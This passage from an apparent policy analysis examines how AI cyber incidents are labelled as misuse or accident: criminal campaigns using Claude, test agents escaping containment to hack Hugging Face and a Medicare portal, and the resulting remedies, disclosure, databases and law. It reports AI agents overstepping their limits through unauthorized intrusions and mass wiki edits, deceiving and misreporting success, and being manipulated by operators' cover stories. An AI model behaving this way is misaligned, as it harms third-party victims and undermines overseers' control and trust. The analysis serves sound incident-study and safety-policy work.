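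An operator could specify much less than that, telling an agent only to make money from cybercrime and leaving it to choose the victims. The intent view would then have to rely on the operator's general wish for a crime, because no human would have picked the targets. That wish is still enough to make the result misuse, but it would be less clear that the operator was the author of each attack.

### When a failure counts as a cause

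The causes view fits these cases best, but it can be too easy to apply without a rule about which causes to count. Almost any event has countless causes, and listing remote ones, such as the invention of the internet, doesn't explain much. A reasonable rule is to count a human purpose or a model's failure only if changing it would probably have changed the harm.

The operator's purpose in GTG-2002 clearly meets this condition, since there would have been no extortion without it. The model's failure probably had more effect on how many organisations suffered than on whether the crime happened at all. If Claude had refused to write the first ransom note, the operator would still have had that victim's data and could have written a note by hand. But if Claude had also refused to continue with later victims, the operator would have lost the tool that was carrying out much of the operation.

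It is less clear how a more suspicious model would have affected the GTG-1002 campaign. The operators might have responded by forging a contract, dividing the tasks more finely or switching to another company's model. The campaign was certainly misuse, and Claude may have contributed to it by believing the operators too readily, but the published evidence doesn't show how much difference that made.

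The evidence is better for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic changed one thing at a time in its replays. The operator's prohibition always stopped the model, while the notice on the company's system did not. So the lack of clear limits and the model's willingness to proceed without permission both helped cause the event, whether or not it counts as an accident.

Guru and colleagues' risk score also counts the model's contribution separately from the attacker's threat, but two cases with the same total may have very different causes.

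None of this makes GTG-2002's operator less guilty, just as a poor lock doesn't excuse a burglar. The intent view rightly separates blame from the quality of the model's safeguards. The Medicare case involved no criminal purpose and no reported deception, so the remaining causes are the agent's own conduct and OpenAI's decision to run it without the safeguards of its public models.

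## How the label affects remedies and incident reports

A developer that treats an intrusion as misuse looks for the person responsible and tries to keep them out, while one that treats it as an accident looks for faults in its own tests and training. Anthropic took the first approach with GTG-1002 and the second after its 2026 test incidents, although Claude had broken into systems without permission in both cases.

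### Which remedies would have helped in both

After the 2025 cases, Anthropic banned accounts, built new detection tools and shared technical indicators. Developers also try to prevent misuse by verifying the identities of security professionals before giving them a model with fewer restrictions. After the accidents of 2026, developers suspended tests, improved test isolation and monitoring, and changed how they train models.

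| Remedy | Response to | Likely effect in the other kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Misuse | None, because the developer or a trusted tester was running the model |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Misuse | Large |
| Shared indicators | Misuse | Some, because they help victims find a break-in |
| Identity checks | Misuse | None, or harmful if approved users get fewer safeguards |
| Isolation from the internet | Accident | Little, because many customers' agents need a connection |
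| Written limits on targets | Accident | Little, because the attacker writes the instructions |
| Real-time monitoring | Accident | Some, if the monitor doesn't rely on the operator's story |
| Repairs to training | Accident | Possibly some |

The classifiers are the clearest example of a remedy for misuse that also works on accidents. Anthropic tested its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Another set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions when Claude Code works without asking for approval, would have blocked two. The incidents happened during tests that ran without such protection. Leaving it out makes sense if classifiers are only meant to stop malicious users, since a test has none.

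Identity checks could even make accidents more likely. Anthropic gives outside testers and some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards. These users don't want to attack strangers, but their agents might do so anyway, as the UK AI Security Institute's agents did. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence after the break-in. This may help Hugging Face defend itself, but an identity check could not have stopped agents that OpenAI was running.

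Suspending a test is more effective than banning an account. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, which was enough to stop the models. But a banned criminal can open another account or switch to another company's model.

Before restarting the tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. These measures directly address the conditions that led to Anthropic's own incidents, but they would hardly have hindered GTG-1002, whose operators wrote their own instructions and wanted Claude to reach other people's systems.

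Changes to training are harder to judge. In April, before it knew about the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking. After the incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed training. According to an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the company paused work on its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold.

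Such repairs might have helped against GTG-2002, because a model less likely to explain away evidence of a crime might have refused to write the ransom notes. They would probably have helped less against GTG-1002, since most of its requests contained little such evidence. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

### When victims and the public found out

| Case | Earliest known break-in | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
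|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | During the ten-day investigation | 13 November 2025 |
| Anthropic's three July disclosures | April 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Hugging Face | About 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face found it itself | 16 July 2026, with OpenAI named on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

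Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks but took about two months to publish. The earliest of the three incidents in the tests went unnoticed for about three months, but Anthropic published six days after identifying them.

The label helps explain both differences. Anthropic was already watching its customers for misuse, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had ended. Publishing early in a misuse case can also show attackers what the investigators know, a risk that doesn't arise with a test because there is no attacker.

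But treating an event as an accident doesn't guarantee quick notice. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. That was 84 days after the break-in, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying this was "way too long". The public heard two weeks after that, and officials' emails and texts described by Information Age show delays in Canberra too.

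The two sides also gave different accounts at first. Novaknown notes that Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account did not mention. The documents later released in parliament include the small test file.

#### Security incident or research finding

Starting in mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI did not disclose this, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the company's September explanation of how its own classification affected what it disclosed.

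OpenAI wrote that it had followed a traditional security playbook for Hugging Face, contacting the victim immediately and telling the public the next day. But it considered the wiki edits misalignment, similar to cases it had already described. It had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question" to discuss in publications about its models. A forum's owner would probably consider 15,000 unwanted edits an incident, whatever they show about alignment.

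OpenAI conceded that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and deployment. On 16 September it published its own framework, along with the six reports mentioned earlier. The company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which events to publish.

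#### What a victim can tell

A victim usually can't tell whether a break-in is misuse or an accident. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not that the agent belonged to a company running a test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own models. That was sensible, because the victim has to remove the intruder and replace stolen passwords in either case.

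Lowenstein Sandler also points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company whose models caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after an outside event prompted a review. GTG-1002's victims similarly depended on Anthropic's records, although Anthropic found that campaign through its own monitoring.

### How databases classify the cases

The OECD's incident monitor collects news reports and uses AI to label them. Its main labels follow ordinary usage. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) describes Claude as "misused by hackers", while its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the break-in to a "malfunction during testing". The OECD counts both events as AI incidents because its definition covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an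 AI system, regardless of intent.

The finer labels are unreliable. The monitor has two entries on Anthropic's tests. The earlier one, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), attributes the harm to the system's "use", while the later one attributes it to a malfunction. The page on GTG-1002 has a separate explanation for each news article. One explanation cites both misuse and malfunction and treats Claude's hallucinations as helping the attackers, although Anthropic reported that the hallucinations hindered them.

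Another entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, has a label that contradicts its summary. It is labelled a hazard, meaning that harm could plausibly happen but has not, yet the summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, another technology company.

The AI Incident Database uses the MIT-led taxonomy described earlier for some of its entries. In *Incident 1263*, an automated classifier put GTG-1002 under malicious actors and misuse, and recorded a human cause and an intentional outcome. It chose the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence, which is odd for a series of break-ins because the taxonomy has a separate subdomain for cyberattacks. The entries on Hugging Face and on Opus 4.7's test have no such classification, so a search by cause or intent would find the espionage but miss both accidents.

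The database's incident counts and dates are also hard to compare across the two categories. It counts the extortion case and unrelated schemes from Anthropic's August 2025 report as one incident, but gives each of the three July 2026 disclosures its own entry. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) is dated 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed Opus 4.7's break-ins, because the company had not said when they happened. The GTG-1002 entry also uses the publication date, so a chart of these dates would partly show when companies chose to publish.

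METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and rates each for overreach and deception. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model then scores each case within its tier. The overreach score reflects how hard the same act would have been for a human, and the deception score reflects how hard the act would have been to discover.

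Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The cases aren't a representative sample, because METR chose the most interesting ones from its own tests and otherwise relied mostly on what companies had published.

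Most of what Claude did for GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 falls outside this list, because the operators wanted it. The false reports of success might qualify, but only if Claude knew they were false. The scale could also cover misuse if it measured overreach against the limits set by the developer and the system's owner. GTG-2002's agent would then score highly for overreach, but perhaps not for deceiving its user.

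### What the law requires

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

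The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights
- death or injury that results from a loss of control over a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the legislature's analysis defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

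Neither of the 2025 cases would have qualified, even if the law had been in force. Nobody has reported a death or injury from them. Ransoms of $500,000 from all 17 organisations in the extortion case would have totalled $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold, although ransoms are only part of the damage. Claude also did not deceive Anthropic, although the operators deceived Claude.

For cyberattacks and extortion, the statute's definition of catastrophic risk also requires that the model acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in, so a far more destructive version of their campaign might still not have met the definition. It is strange that a criminal's supervision of an agent could exempt the developer from reporting, since the victims are no better off.

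The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, says the veto was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

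When an incident does qualify, the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a short report that gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The last item would identify an accident in a developer's own tests, but it would not distinguish a customer's misuse from an accident with a customer's agent.

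LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public might not have access to companies' reports. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, and the first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York and Illinois have also passed laws covering incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

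#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the code's third draft called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but didn't explain how to do that analysis. The final code of July 2025 kept both requirements. It gives developers two to 15 days to submit a first report, depending on the harm.

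The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI system can lead to these directly or indirectly, and the definition doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the harm.

The EU rules would therefore cover the 2025 cases much more easily than California's. GTG-2002 stole patient records, which could breach Europeans' data protection rights if any of the patients were European. GTG-1002 stole information from large companies and government agencies, and the code specifically mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, which was before the espionage campaign but after at least some of the extortion. But Anthropic has not named the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether the harm was serious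 enough or any of it happened in Europe.

### What a report on an agent should contain

Ezell and colleagues proposed a way to investigate incidents without first classifying them as misuse or accident. They look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how people built and trained the agent, including its scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, make a sound decision or carry that decision out. They use "cognitive" to describe the agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

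| Kind of cause | GTG-2002 | Mythos 5's test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that did not make Claude refuse | Training that left Claude reckless |
| Contextual | The cover story in the instruction file | A false statement that the internet was unavailable |
| Cognitive | Continuing when the requests revealed extortion | Explaining away evidence that the internet was real |

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact version of the model, its settings, the tools it had, and a record of its activity with sensitive details removed. They also want developers to keep the complete record, including prompts, reasoning and timestamped actions, and give it to investigators on request. Existing databases rarely have any of this because they depend on news stories and voluntary submissions.

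Such records could settle several disputes about the 2025 cases. Prompt timestamps would show how often GTG-2002's operator intervened, and Claude's written reasoning would give some evidence of whether it accepted GTG-1002's cover story. So far, the public has more of this evidence about the accidents, because Anthropic released Mythos 5's transcript but only simulated examples for GTG-2002. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish stolen data or a working attack, but it could still give an independent investigator confidential access.

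The label can also determine whether the record survives. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' prompts and the model's replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for the company to keep nothing. If an honest customer's agent broke into a stranger's network and nobody flagged it, the evidence could be deleted within a month. Anthropic found the April break-ins in July because it still had the test transcripts. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records for longer where incidents are more likely or could do more damage. That would be a sensible rule for any agent that tests the security of live networks.
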